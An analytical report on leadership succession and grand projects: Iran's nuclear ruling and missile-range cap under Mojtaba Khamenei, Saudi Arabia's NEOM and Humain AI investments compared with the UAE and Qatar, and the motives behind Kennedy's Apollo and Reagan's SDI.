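Iran's nuclear programme began under the Shah, but Ali Khamenei's religious ruling against nuclear weapons dates from the early 2000s. In August 2005 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, that Islam forbade producing, stockpiling or using nuclear weapons. The government never published a clear text of the ruling. An opinion article in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, cites a summary on Khamenei's website that calls both building and using nuclear weapons a sin. Isfahani (2026), a member of an exile opposition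 group, argues in the opinion article *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits* that the ruling banned only their use.

Such a ruling, or fatwa, is one qualified jurist's opinion of what religious law requires. In Shia Islam, which most Iranians follow, another jurist may disagree, and a jurist may revise his own opinion if circumstances change. Believers are normally expected to follow a living jurist. Many scholars let people keep following one who has died, but usually only if a living jurist permits it. The National's article concludes that a ruling can outlast its author but that its authority depends on his successors restating it. Mojtaba could therefore weaken the ban by never mentioning it.

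Ali Khamenei's opinion bound the state because he also ruled it, and his son has inherited that power. It is less clear whether Mojtaba has the religious standing to issue a contrary opinion. Since 1989 the constitution has not required the leader to be a cleric of the highest rank, and most senior clerics gave his appointment a muted response. The clerical establishment was still building up his credentials in December, according to *Why Tehran Is Suddenly Building Mojtaba Khamenei's Religious Credentials* (Oghbai, 2026), which was published by an exile opposition group. He may not need to win a theological argument, though, because Khomeini held in 1988 that the interests of the Islamic state could override other religious rules.

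So far the new leadership has kept the ruling. Rezaei told Al Jazeera in September that Iran was still committed to it, but added that "we do not know what will happen in the future", according to *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

Pressure to abandon the pre-war nuclear doctrine grew during the autumn. On 30 October a senior Friday prayer leader, whose post is filled by the supreme leader, called a new nuclear doctrine "a national demand" and urged officials to bring Mojtaba a proposal. The next day Rezaei said that Iran's leaders were debating whether to keep the existing doctrine if war broke out again, according to *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons*, The Jerusalem Post's summary of reporting by *The New York Times*. On 22 November a senior general, Mohammad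 Jafar Asadi, said that religious rulings on making nuclear bombs could change, but that only qualified jurists could decide this. *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?* (Goldberg, 2026), from another Israeli outlet, notes that he did not announce a reversal.

Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be a separate step. The treaty bars Iran from making nuclear weapons and requires it to accept inspections, but a member can leave with three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. In September lawmakers submitted a bill to withdraw. According to the Egyptian site Vetogate, another lawmaker, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, replied that Iran would stay in the treaty on instructions from higher officials and should leave only once it had a bomb.

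By mid-November the Assembly of Experts had joined the calls to reconsider Iran's membership of the NPT, Iranian state television reported (Press TV, *Iran's NPT exit debate*, 2026). Rezaei had made withdrawal conditional on fighting resuming, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume*, 2026). On 23 November the foreign ministry repeated that it had made no decision, according to RT, also a Russian state outlet.

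### The cap on missile range

The cap was a policy, so Iran could drop it without consulting a jurist. A range of 2,000 kilometres covers Israel, the whole Arabian Peninsula and parts of Greece. Iran could respect the cap and still threaten Israel, its main enemy, and nearby American bases, while giving most of Europe less reason to feel threatened.

The cap may have been lifted before Ali Khamenei's death. Three days before the war, Iranian media quoted the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, as saying that Iran deliberately kept its missiles within the cap, according to Xinhua. But he was about to negotiate with the Americans and had good reason to sound reassuring. According to Isfahani, a lawmaker had claimed months earlier that Ali Khamenei had lifted the cap. If the lawmaker was right, the son only made his father's decision public.

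On 20 March, less than two weeks after Mojtaba's appointment, Iran reportedly fired two missiles towards the American and British base on Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian officials demand Khamenei order ICBM development* cites *The Wall Street Journal*'s report of the launch, which Tehran denied. Isfahani, a critic of the regime, treats the launch as a desperate act by commanders while the leader was in hiding, so it is poor evidence of what Mojtaba wanted.

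The clearest change came in the autumn, when Iran said it had lifted its limit on missile range. In the order published on 31 October, Mojtaba told his commanders to respond to any threat with "no geographical limit". A week later, when a reporter asked about the range limit, the Guards' spokesman, Hossein Mohebbi, said, "That restriction has been lifted for us." His wording suggests that someone above the Guards had lifted it, but he did not say who or when, and he did not claim that Iran had a longer-range missile. ABC News' *Iran says it has lifted its self-imposed limit on missile ranges* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Iran is not known to have one, although American officials think it could adapt technology from its space programme.

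### Did the succession change policy?

Both ideas predate Mojtaba's succession. In November 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Ali Khamenei, said that Iran would probably extend its missiles' range and would change its nuclear doctrine if its existence was threatened. Another adviser, Ali Larijani, warned in April 2025 that an American or Israeli attack could force Iran to build nuclear weapons despite the ruling. Israel attacked two months later, and during the 12 days of fighting the foreign ministry said that parliament was preparing a bill to leave the treaty.

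The war is a simple reason why it might have intensified. Analysts quoted by *The New York Times* think Ali Khamenei hoped that uncertainty about Iran's intentions would deter an attack without his having to build a bomb. Israel and the United States attacked in 2025 and again in 2026, so the policy had failed at its main purpose, and any successor would have had to face that failure.

Yet the 2025 war did not officially change either limit. The old leader held to his position for eight months after Iran lost nuclear sites to American bombs. His death removed the one man who could refuse such a change on both religious and political grounds, and his refusal after the first war is the best evidence that his death mattered. That evidence is still weak, because the second war was far more damaging and might have changed his mind too if he had lived.

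It is harder to show that the heir's own needs drove the change. A little-known son with modest religious credentials might want to prove himself by defying the United States. But his claim to rule rests heavily on his father's martyrdom, and overturning his father's best-known ruling could offend people who revere his father for it. Senior clerics might also question his authority to do so. His need for legitimacy could therefore make him more cautious about nuclear weapons, even if it makes him bolder about missiles.

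Dependence on the Guards would produce much the same result. They control the missiles and would welcome permission to build better ones, but a religious ruling is outside their competence, as General Asadi acknowledged. But ordinary caution during a war would also produce this result. Announcing a longer missile range carries little risk, whereas trying to build a bomb could bring another attack before the bomb was finished. Kourosh Ahmadi, a former Iranian diplomat, has made this argument against the bomb in the reformist newspaper *Shargh*.

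The war and the succession are also hard to separate because the war influenced the choice of leader. Rouhani and the current president, Masoud Pezeshkian, still support a peaceful nuclear doctrine, so the attacks have not led every senior politician to the same view. A different successor might have defended both limits more firmly, but the Assembly was unlikely to choose such a leader during the bombing. Clemenceau's appointment in 1917 involved the same selection effect.

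Age explains little here. Mojtaba is 30 years younger than his father, and research on close elections suggests that younger leaders are more prone to conflict, but he took office after the fighting had started. Ali Khamenei was in his early sixties when he issued the ruling, so extreme old age does not explain his restraint either.

A dated order lifting the missile range cap would be the best evidence of whether the succession caused the change in policy. If Ali Khamenei signed it, the succession was not the cause. If Mojtaba signed it, the date would show whether he acted at once or only after the talks with Washington had stalled. Funding for new engines or flight tests would also show whether the policy had changed in practice.

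A lasting peace would be another test. If the war is the main cause, the demands for a bomb and for leaving the treaty should fade once the fighting and the blockade end. They should continue if Mojtaba needs to prove himself, or if the Guards are using him to get what they have long wanted. Evidence from the summer weakly supports the war as the main cause. State television's *Imam Khamenei's historic fatwa against nuclear weapons through lens of civilization-building jurisprudence* (Press TV, 2026) was still praising the ruling in July, during negotiations, and the strongest calls to abandon it came after the talks had lapsed. However, lawmakers had asked Mojtaba to order intercontinental missiles as early as June. In November the debate continued even though the American midterm elections seemed to have made a new full-scale attack less likely, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible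 shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

Researchers would need a case in which Mojtaba and the Guards disagreed to separate his wishes from theirs. The instruction to stay in the treaty could be such a case if it came from him and the commanders opposed it, but Ardestani did not name the officials who gave it.

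## Saudi Arabia's crown prince and the Gulf monarchies' investments in technology

Power has also passed from father to son in Saudi Arabia, but the father, King Salman, is still alive and chose the heir himself. He named Mohammed bin Salman crown prince in June 2017, when the prince was 31, in a kingdom that old men had governed for decades. The crown prince has since put the state's oil money into sport, video games, AI and a new city in the desert. Older rulers in the region have made some of the same large investments, so his youth may not explain them.

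### From brother to brother, then to a son

After the kingdom's founder, Ibn Saud, died in 1953, the throne passed from one of his sons to the next. European kings under a similar succession rule lost their thrones more often than any others in Kokkonen and Sundell's study. In Saudi Arabia the main problem was old age, because the heirs were older at each succession. *A Fourth Saudi State* (Steinberg, 2026) describes a government in which a dozen or more princes had to agree on important decisions, although many were too ill to work regularly. Two crown princes died in 2011 and 2012, aged 83 and 79. Salman became king in January 2015 at 79, and many reports say he had suffered a stroke and had dementia.

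Within days Salman made Mohammed bin Salman, who was 29, defence minister, head of the royal court and chairman of a new economic council. Good Authority's *Breaking the Saudi rules of succession* points out that his rise contradicted scholars of the kingdom, who had long treated age as an important qualification for high office. In April 2015 the king dismissed his half-brother Muqrin as crown prince, gave the post to his nephew Mohammed bin Nayef, the interior minister, and put Mohammed bin Salman next in line.

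In June 2017, followers of the king's son, Mohammed bin Salman, reportedly held Crown Prince Mohammed bin Nayef overnight in the king's palace in Mecca, without his medicine for diabetes and high blood pressure, until he gave up his position. The king had replaced a 57-year-old heir with a 31-year-old. In *Saudi Arabia's Game of Thrones*, Haykel (2017) called this a break with decades of rule by consensus. That November, the new crown prince removed the commander of the National Guard and detained about 200 businessmen, officials and officers, and about a dozen princes, in a Riyadh hotel. He later said the detainees had handed over about $100 billion. According to Steinberg, no rival prince has since had the forces to stage a coup.

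Saudi Arabia is close to a personalist regime, although it is still a monarchy. In 2017, The New Arab's *Game of Thobes* described a shift from a solid "dynastic monarchy", in which relatives check the king, to a more brittle form of one-man rule. King Salman could still dismiss the crown prince, his son, by royal order, but there is little evidence that he overrules him. The crown-prince problem, in which a named heir has a reason to seize power early, has not caused visible conflict between them so far, perhaps because the son already has most of the power and can expect the throne soon.

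Mohammed bin Salman has no heir of his own. Brown (2017) notes in *All in the Family* that the succession procedure changed when the prince was appointed. Under the new rule, once the throne passes beyond Ibn Saud's sons, the king and the crown prince must come from different branches of the family. Mohammed bin Salman would have to change that rule to leave the throne to one of his sons.

### Why a young heir needed new supporters

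The Saudi monarchy used to rely on princes who shared power and on Wahhabi clerics, who had given the family religious approval since the 1740s. Mohammed bin Salman weakened both groups. Arab Center Washington DC's *Is Power Trumping Legitimacy in Saudi Arabia?* argues that this upset the balance on which the family's rule had depended.

Steinberg argues that the crown prince has sought new sources of support in Saudi nationalism and among women and the young. He allowed cinemas and concerts, stopped the religious police from making arrests and gave women much more freedom. But Steinberg thinks young people's continued support depends mainly on whether he can build an economy that survives the end of oil. On this view, a ruler who cannot claim seniority has to offer results, and big investments are one way to promise them.

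Mohammed bin Salman announced Vision 2030, his plan to reduce Saudi Arabia's dependence on oil, in April 2016, when he was 30 and bin Nayef was still ahead of him in the succession. The plan gave him a national programme of his own while he was competing for the throne.

Surveys of young Saudis are harder to interpret. In the 2018 Arab Youth Survey, a public-relations firm's poll of people aged 18 to 24, about nine in ten young Saudis supported Mohammed bin Salman's appointment as crown prince. But people may hesitate to criticize him to an interviewer. Steinberg describes a man whom a Saudi court sentenced to 20 years in prison for mocking the ruling family from an anonymous Twitter account.

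A better study, *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020) by Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, privately asked young married men in Riyadh about a policy instead of the ruler. The vast majority supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. Men who learned the true figure from the researchers became more willing to help their wives look for work. The crown prince's social reforms were therefore probably more popular than they looked. The study does not show that young Saudis would turn against him if his cities or data centres failed.

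### Vision 2030, NEOM and The Line

The main instrument of Vision 2030 is the Public Investment Fund (PIF), a state fund that the crown prince and a few associates control. Its assets grew from $150 billion in 2015 to more than $900 billion at the end of 2025, according to Arab News' *Public Investment Fund revenue rises 9% to $120bn* (2026). The kingdom has invested in tourism, football, electric cars and, through a separate foundation, research on ageing.

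| Investment | Plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NEOM | A $500 billion development on the Red Sea, announced in October 2017 | Much smaller than planned |
| The Line, part of NEOM | A city 170 km long for nine million people, announced in January 2021 | Scaled back |
| NEOM Stadium | A $2.5 billion World Cup venue at The Line | On hold and likely to be cancelled |
| Humain | An AI company, launched in May 2025 | Building data centres and seeking outside money |

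The Line was to consist of two parallel walls of buildings, 500 metres high and 200 metres apart, with no roads or cars between them. By 2024, the press was reporting that only 2.4 kilometres were due by 2030. *The Line at a Crossroads* (Poston, 2026) compares the original design with its financial and physical limits. Gulf Times' *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue* (2026) cites an October 2026 Reuters report that the government was likely to drop the NEOM stadium planned for the tournament. The Economist's *Saudi Arabia's $1trn wealth pot suffers an identity crisis* (2026) describes NEOM as a $50 billion development, a tenth of the figure announced in 2017.

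Kern (2026), in the Swiss analysis *Wie Saudi-Arabiens Megaprojekte zur Billionenfalle wurden*, blames the megaprojects' trouble on bad incentives, missing investors and continued dependence on oil. Ali Shihabi, a Saudi commentator who has served on NEOM's advisory board, sees the cuts as a strength. In *From Neom to wartime logistics, Saudi Arabia has learned to pivot* (2026), he argues that the government changed course decisively instead of clinging to its first plan. Both could be right, since a ruler whom nobody can contradict can easily start a bad project and can also stop it without persuading a parliament.

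When Mohammed bin Salman became heir, an analyst at the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington (AGSI) predicted that regional politics and economic realities, rather than his own family, would limit him. NEOM fits that prediction because it ran short of money, while no group of princes blocked it.

The crown prince's youth is a poor explanation for his plan to build a city in the desert. In 2005 King Abdullah, who was about 80, announced King Abdullah Economic City, a city for two million people that was also on the Red Sea coast. By 2018 it had only several thousand residents. The Line was far more extravagant, so the crown prince's youth or the lack of anyone to restrain him may still explain its scale.

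### Humain

Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, the PIF's AI company. The company builds data centres, rents out computing power and sells products based on Allam, its Arabic language model. Its partners include Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Cisco, Microsoft, Qualcomm and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

Companies measure the size of an AI data centre by the electricity it can draw. Humain plans 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). Saudi Arabia's data centres had a combined capacity of 0.47 gigawatts in early 2026, up from 0.07 in 2021.

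Humain's first order from Nvidia, in May 2025, was for 18,000 advanced chips. In October 2026 the companies announced plans for another 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips, with deliveries continuing into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an American customer Humain did not name will use 50 of the 84 megawatts. The 2030 target would require about 600,000 chips at the same number of chips per megawatt.

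Humain began work on its first two data centres, in Riyadh and Dammam, in 2025. In September 2026, Humain and a Saudi developer, DataVolt, started building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Oxagon is the industrial port of NEOM, the region that the crown prince first presented as a model for city life.

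Humain's plans are large compared with the company's value. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the cost of another 100-megawatt centre at $1 billion. At that price, 1.9 gigawatts would cost about $19 billion and 6 gigawatts about $60 billion, probably excluding the chips. The PIF has sold 49 percent of Humain for $2.6 billion, which values the company at about $5.3 billion, or less than 1 percent of the fund's assets.

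Most of the money still comes from the state. Saudi Aramco, the national oil company, bought the 49 percent, and the PIF owns shares in Aramco. In November Humain also agreed to $667 million of financing from a state infrastructure fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain is now looking for outside investors, and its chief executive hopes to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029, before the company would have built most of its data centres.

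### Effects of the war with Iran

The war has made it harder for Saudi Arabia to attract investors. In October 2026 the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen, attacked Riyadh's airport. The attacks forced the cancellation of the PIF's annual investment conference, The Economist reports. On 19 November Houthi missiles damaged the fund's headquarters.

Humain told Bloomberg in September, before the attacks on Riyadh, that its timetable had not changed. It also had good reason to sound confident, because it was preparing to sell shares. Construction started at Oxagon in September and another data centre in Riyadh was put out to tender in October, which is better evidence that work was continuing.

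The war harmed the United Arab Emirates at first but also brought it some benefit. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes how Iranian drones and missiles endangered the construction of data centres there while American chip exports stalled. In July the US government loosened its export rules for the country, citing Emirati support for the American campaign against Iran as one of the reasons (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026).

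### Oil, Washington and investment returns

The need to diversify away from oil explains the start of Vision 2030 at least as well as the crown prince's search for supporters does. The price of oil fell from above $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to below $30 in January 2016, and the government ran a deficit of nearly $100 billion in 2015, so any Saudi ruler would have needed a plan. The kingdom had already been announcing plans to diversify since the 1970s.

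The two explanations are hard to separate because the crown prince needs the economy to grow under either one. The number of jobs a project creates is a partial test. A ruler who mainly wanted the gratitude of young Saudis would favour projects that employ many of them, such as tourism and entertainment. A data centre needs few workers once it is running, so Humain fits this motive less well, although it may still bring prestige. Steinberg also suggests that the PIF has a simpler political use, giving the crown prince money to protect his rule in a crisis.

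AI suits the Gulf states because they have cheap energy, empty land and money to invest, all of which American AI companies want. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* reports that the Gulf countries increasingly see AI as central to their future after oil. Selling computing power would let Saudi Arabia sell some of its energy in another form, though the kingdom would still depend on energy.

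Ties with Washington are a third motive. Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain the day before President Trump arrived in Riyadh in May 2025. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst quoted by Hancock, thinks outside investors would help Humain reach an agreement with Washington that secures its access to American chips. A government that relies on the United States for its defence might also hope that American data centres on its territory would give Washington another reason to protect it.

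Investment returns are a poor explanation for the overall programme. Tim Callen of the Arab Gulf States Institute, whose calculations The Economist cites, estimates that the PIF lost 2.2 percent on its investments in 2024 and about twice that in 2025. At those rates, $100 invested at the start of 2024 would have fallen to about $93.50 by the end of 2025, while global stock markets rose by more than 40 percent. The PIF itself reported a net profit of $17 billion for 2025 and an average annual return of 5.8 percent since 2017. The figures can differ because profit includes the earnings of companies the fund controls, while an investment return also depends on changes in the value of the fund's holdings.

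The crown prince may have wanted good returns despite getting poor ones, and the fund may now care about them more. MEED's *PIF's 2025 results back 2026-30 strategy shift* (2026) describes a more disciplined approach to investing. But the fund's managers had little reason to demand a profit from NEOM while the project's most powerful supporter was their chairman.

### The same investment by an older ruler

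Mohamed bin Zayed, the president of the United Arab Emirates, is 24 years older than Mohammed bin Salman and invested in AI earlier. In 2017, when he was 56 and already governing in place of his sick half-brother, his government appointed a minister for AI. G42, the country's main AI company, was founded in 2018. Mohamed bin Zayed's brother Tahnoon, the national security adviser, chairs G42 and MGX, a state-backed fund created in 2024 that has invested in OpenAI and xAI.

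The largest Emirati project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. It includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data centre that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle. *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*, from the Center on Global Energy Policy, describes the campus as the world's largest AI data centre outside the United States.

Qatar moved into AI later. Its emir, Tamim bin Hamad, is 46 and has ruled since his father abdicated in 2013. The country's sovereign wealth fund invested in the American AI company Anthropic in 2025 and set up its own AI company, Qai, that December. Qai announced a $20 billion venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield.

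| | Saudi Arabia | United Arab Emirates | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs policy | Mohammed bin Salman, 41 | Mohamed bin Zayed, 65 | Tamim bin Hamad, 46 |
| How he gained power | Displaced an older cousin in 2017 | Governed for his sick half-brother, then succeeded him in 2022 | His father abdicated in 2013 |
| Main AI company | Humain, 2025 | G42, 2018 | Qai, 2025 |
| Largest plan | More than 6 GW by 2034 | A 5 GW campus | A $20 billion joint venture |

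If rulers aged 41, 46 and 65 make similar investments, youth is not the cause. A need to justify an irregular rise to power is not the cause either, because neither Mohamed bin Zayed nor Tamim pushed aside an older heir as Mohammed bin Salman did. All three countries have oil or gas, large state funds, close ties with Washington and a ruling family that no parliament can stop. They also compete, and Saudi Arabia may have created Humain partly to rival G42.

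A longer time horizon does not explain the difference either. By ordinary American death rates, a man of 41 has a better than four in five chance of living another 25 years, and a man of 65 has about a one in four chance. If rulers cared only about what they would live to see, Mohamed bin Zayed should have been less interested in projects for the age after oil. But he named his son Khaled crown prince of Abu Dhabi in 2023, so he may care about what his family will inherit. Data centres also start to earn money within a few years, unlike The Line, whose designers planned for 2045. The Saudi crown prince's long horizon could therefore help explain The Line, but an older ruler has nearly as much reason to buy chips.

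As a young defence minister, Mohammed bin Salman led Saudi Arabia into Yemen's civil war in 2015, and he supported the blockade of Qatar in 2017. Both decisions fit Bertoli and colleagues' finding that younger leaders are more prone to conflict. But Mohamed bin Zayed, who was in his mid-fifties, joined him in both.

Three monarchies are too few to rule out a smaller effect of age. The Emirates have no project as extreme as The Line. The nearest equivalent is Masdar City, a low-carbon town that Abu Dhabi announced in 2006, when Mohamed bin Zayed was 45. Its completion date was later moved from 2016 to 2030. Perhaps he too was more ambitious about cities when he was younger, or he learned from that delay.

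### What Washington asked for in return for chips

The United States has mainly tried to stop China from obtaining or using the chips. In late 2023 it effectively barred the export of Nvidia's best chips to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, because both had close ties with Chinese technology companies, according to ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw*. G42 then agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42 to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each if they met security and reporting requirements.

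The July 2026 rule for the Emirates went further. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) sets out its main terms.

1. Only the Emirati government and named companies can receive advanced chips without a licence. They include G42, its affiliate Core42, and American companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI. Every final user of the chips must be on the list.

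2. Exporters still need a licence to send chips to a company with its headquarters in China, or for training AI models on behalf of Chinese companies for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

3. The approvals for G42 and Core42 end on 6 April 2027 unless the two become American companies. G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American investors, Hancock reports.

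4. The government will look favourably on licence applications that involve MGX.

The Emirates also repeated a promise to match their domestic AI spending with investment in American data centres. Saudi Arabia did not receive the same status (Gulf Times, *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*, 2026), so Humain still depends on individual licences.

None of the terms that Covington lists requires G42 to test a model for dangerous abilities, limit the size of a training run or admit independent safety inspectors. These security conditions would do little to prevent an accident with an AI system that an approved company had trained. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds gaps in the governance and oversight of the Gulf deals. Leber and colleagues think it is unclear what Washington received for relaxing its rules. Critics also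 suspect a conflict of interest. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a company linked to Trump's family, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule.

### Who bears the risk

The risk to the Gulf rulers themselves is mostly financial and political. The PIF's debt has reached nearly $200 billion, or 21 percent of its assets, compared with the 10 to 15 percent that the consultancy Bain considers typical of large state funds. If demand for computing falls, Humain could be left with expensive chips that lose value quickly. Losing all of Humain's current value would not threaten the monarchy, but the failure of Vision 2030 as a whole might, if Steinberg is right about what young Saudis expect.

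Hosting AI also makes these governments more dependent on Washington, which can change its export rules, and gives their enemies more targets. *Silicon Sandstorms*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that Gulf governments could use advanced AI to monitor and repress their citizens.

The risk of losing control of a very capable AI system depends mainly on the American and Chinese companies that develop the leading models. Humain and Emirati research groups train their own models, but the Gulf states mostly buy AI, host it and invest in the companies that make it. Their money and electricity may help those companies build more powerful systems sooner, but decisions about how to test and release those systems are made outside the Gulf.

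## Presidents and grand projects: Apollo, the Strategic Defense Initiative and Golden Dome

An American president has less freedom to spend than a Gulf ruler, because Congress votes on most of the money every year. But three presidents have committed large sums to technology that did not yet exist. John F. Kennedy was 43 in May 1961, when he proposed landing a man on the Moon. Ronald Reagan was 72 in March 1983, when he called for a defence against nuclear missiles. Donald Trump was 78 in May 2025, when he announced such a defence, the Golden Dome.

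The Strategic Defense Initiative and Golden Dome are high-stakes technology projects because missile defences could make nuclear war less or more likely. Apollo was not high-stakes, since losing the race to the Moon would have humiliated the United States without endangering it. This section includes Apollo because it was at least as ambitious as the other two and because tapes of Kennedy's private meetings about it survive.

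### Telling a legacy motive from a strategic one

A president with a strategic motive wants his country to gain on a rival and does not mind who gets the credit, unlike a president with a legacy motive. Most grand projects could serve both purposes, and a president who can run again also wants votes. Four kinds of evidence help to distinguish these motives, though none is decisive.

1. Private records. A president has less reason to sound noble in a diary or a closed meeting than in a speech. He may still be performing, though. Kennedy's recorder had to be switched on by hand, according to the JFK Library (2011), so he knew which conversations historians might one day hear.

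2. Timing. If a decision closely follows a rival's success, the rival is the likely cause. If it follows a diagnosis, or comes as the president's last term runs out, his own situation deserves more weight.

3. Costs that no other goal explains. A president who pays extra to finish a project just before he leaves office, or refuses to share it when sharing would help, may be paying for credit.

4. Deadlines. A completion date just before the end of a term suggests that the president wants to be there. But he may also fear that his successor will cancel a useful project, which is a strategic reason to hurry.

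### Kennedy and the Moon

In his first weeks in office, Kennedy approved extra money for a large rocket but little for Apollo, which then aimed only to fly around the Moon. On 12 April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man, Yuri Gagarin, into orbit. A week later an invasion of Cuba by CIA-trained exiles collapsed at the Bay of Pigs. On 20 April Kennedy asked his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, whether there was a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". By 25 May he had chosen a Moon landing, although the country had only 15 minutes' experience of human spaceflight. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* treats Gagarin's flight as the trigger and the effect of the Bay of Pigs as less clear.

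Nothing about Kennedy's age, health or term changed during those weeks, so the timing suggests that he was responding to the Soviet Union. A tape from 21 November 1962 supports this. Kennedy and his advisers were discussing whether to give NASA about $440 million more that year, which might move the first landing from October to May 1967. NASA's administrator, James Webb, doubted that the money would save much time. In Day's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Webb calls the landing one of several top priorities, and Kennedy insists that it comes first. Kennedy says the Soviet Union "has made this a test of the system", so research with no bearing on the landing can wait. Without that test, he says, the country should not spend so much, because he is "not that interested in space".

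Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo* puts that last remark in context. Kennedy also told Webb that learning about space was good and that he would spend reasonable amounts on it, but that he would not spend billions a year unless the United States beat the Soviets.

Both possible landing dates fell within what would have been Kennedy's second term, ending in January 1969. If he had cared only about being in office for the landing, six months would have made no difference. He told Webb that finishing second by six months would be "very serious", but he did not fund the faster schedule. Webb defended a broader programme in a letter of 30 November, and the talk of paying for an earlier landing then ended, according to the NASA Office of Logic Design.

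On 18 September 1963 Kennedy asked Webb whether the moon landing would come "in our period" if he won re-election, and Webb said it would take longer. Kennedy then asked whether a landing was a good idea at all and whether instruments could do the job more cheaply. Much of the conversation concerned the 1964 election. Kennedy expected no spectacular American flights for more than a year, worried that the programme looked like a "stunt" and wanted a military justification for it. The National Coalition for History reads the exchange as Kennedy reflecting on his legacy, but his concern about the election explains his questions at least as well.

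Two days later, at the United Nations, Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the Moon with the Soviet Union. The Space Review suggests that the September tape may explain why. He had made a similar offer to Nikita Khrushchev in June 1961, only ten days after announcing the programme. These offers make it unlikely that Kennedy wanted all the credit, though a joint landing could have given him a different kind of legacy.

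Kennedy was killed that November, but NASA kept his deadline of the end of the decade. George Mueller, the new head of its crewed programme, had calculated that at the current pace the first landing might not come until 1971. He made up the time by cutting test flights, and NASA flew the Saturn V rocket without a crew only twice instead of the planned six times. Three astronauts died in a launch-pad fire in 1967. The second uncrewed Saturn V flight suffered engine failures, and the next Saturn V carried three men around the Moon in December 1968. Astronauts landed in July 1969, six months after Kennedy's second term would have ended.

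### Reagan's shield

In a speech on 23 March 1983, Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), began with research into lasers, particle beams and interceptors, some of them based in orbit, that might destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Reagan consulted few people. The heads of the armed forces had recommended more work on missile defence in February but did not expect a speech so soon, and Secretary of State George Shultz learned of it only two days beforehand.

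Reagan's diary suggests that he believed in the idea. After the February meeting he wrote that he wanted to protect people, not avenge them. On the night of the speech he noted that the work "might take 20 yrs. or more", by which time he would be at least 92. He therefore set no deadline that would let him unveil a finished shield as president. His interest also predated his presidency. In 1979, at 68, he toured the military headquarters that watches for missile attacks and learned that the country could not stop a single missile.

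Domestic politics helps explain why Reagan spoke in 1983. Congress had refused to fund production of the new MX missile three months earlier, and a popular movement wanted to freeze the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals.

Within days, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused Reagan of trying to disarm the Soviet Union. A defence could look like preparation for an attack because a shield works better against a weakened enemy. If a country has 300 missiles and its rival's shield can stop 20, then 280 get through in a full attack. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 285 on the ground, the shield can stop the 15 that are left. A shield that is little use against a full attack can therefore make a first strike more tempting. It can also lead the weaker side to fire early because it fears such a strike.

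The Soviet government worked on space weapons and ways to defeat SDI. Pavel Podvig, who studied a Soviet arms official's papers, found that many of these projects began before Reagan's speech. He also found that Soviet experts came to think they could counter SDI without matching it, which is evidence against the popular belief that the programme bankrupted the Soviet Union.

American physicists had doubts too. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society, which had access to classified research, reviewed the lasers and particle beams. It estimated that their power and beam quality had to improve at least a hundredfold, and that it would take another decade or more of research just to decide whether such weapons could work. The panel did not assess rocket-powered interceptors, which SDI's managers were coming to favour.

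SDI had its greatest effect on diplomacy at Reykjavik in October 1986. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to eliminate their nuclear weapons within ten years, but Gorbachev insisted that SDI research stay in the laboratory for that decade. Reagan refused, and the talks collapsed. He probably did not see the programme mainly as a bargaining chip, because he could hardly have hoped for a better offer in return for limiting it.

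The notes from Reykjavik also contain unusually good evidence about legacy. According to the American record, Reagan imagined the two men returning to Iceland in ten years, each with his country's last missile, for a huge party. He joked that he would be so old by then that Gorbachev would not recognize him. In the Soviet record, Gorbachev told him that an agreement would make him a great president. Reagan clearly liked the idea of such a legacy, but he gave up that legacy to keep SDI. Either he thought the country needed the shield, or he was more attached to a project of his own than to an achievement he would have to share. His repeated offers to give the Soviets the technology favour the first explanation.

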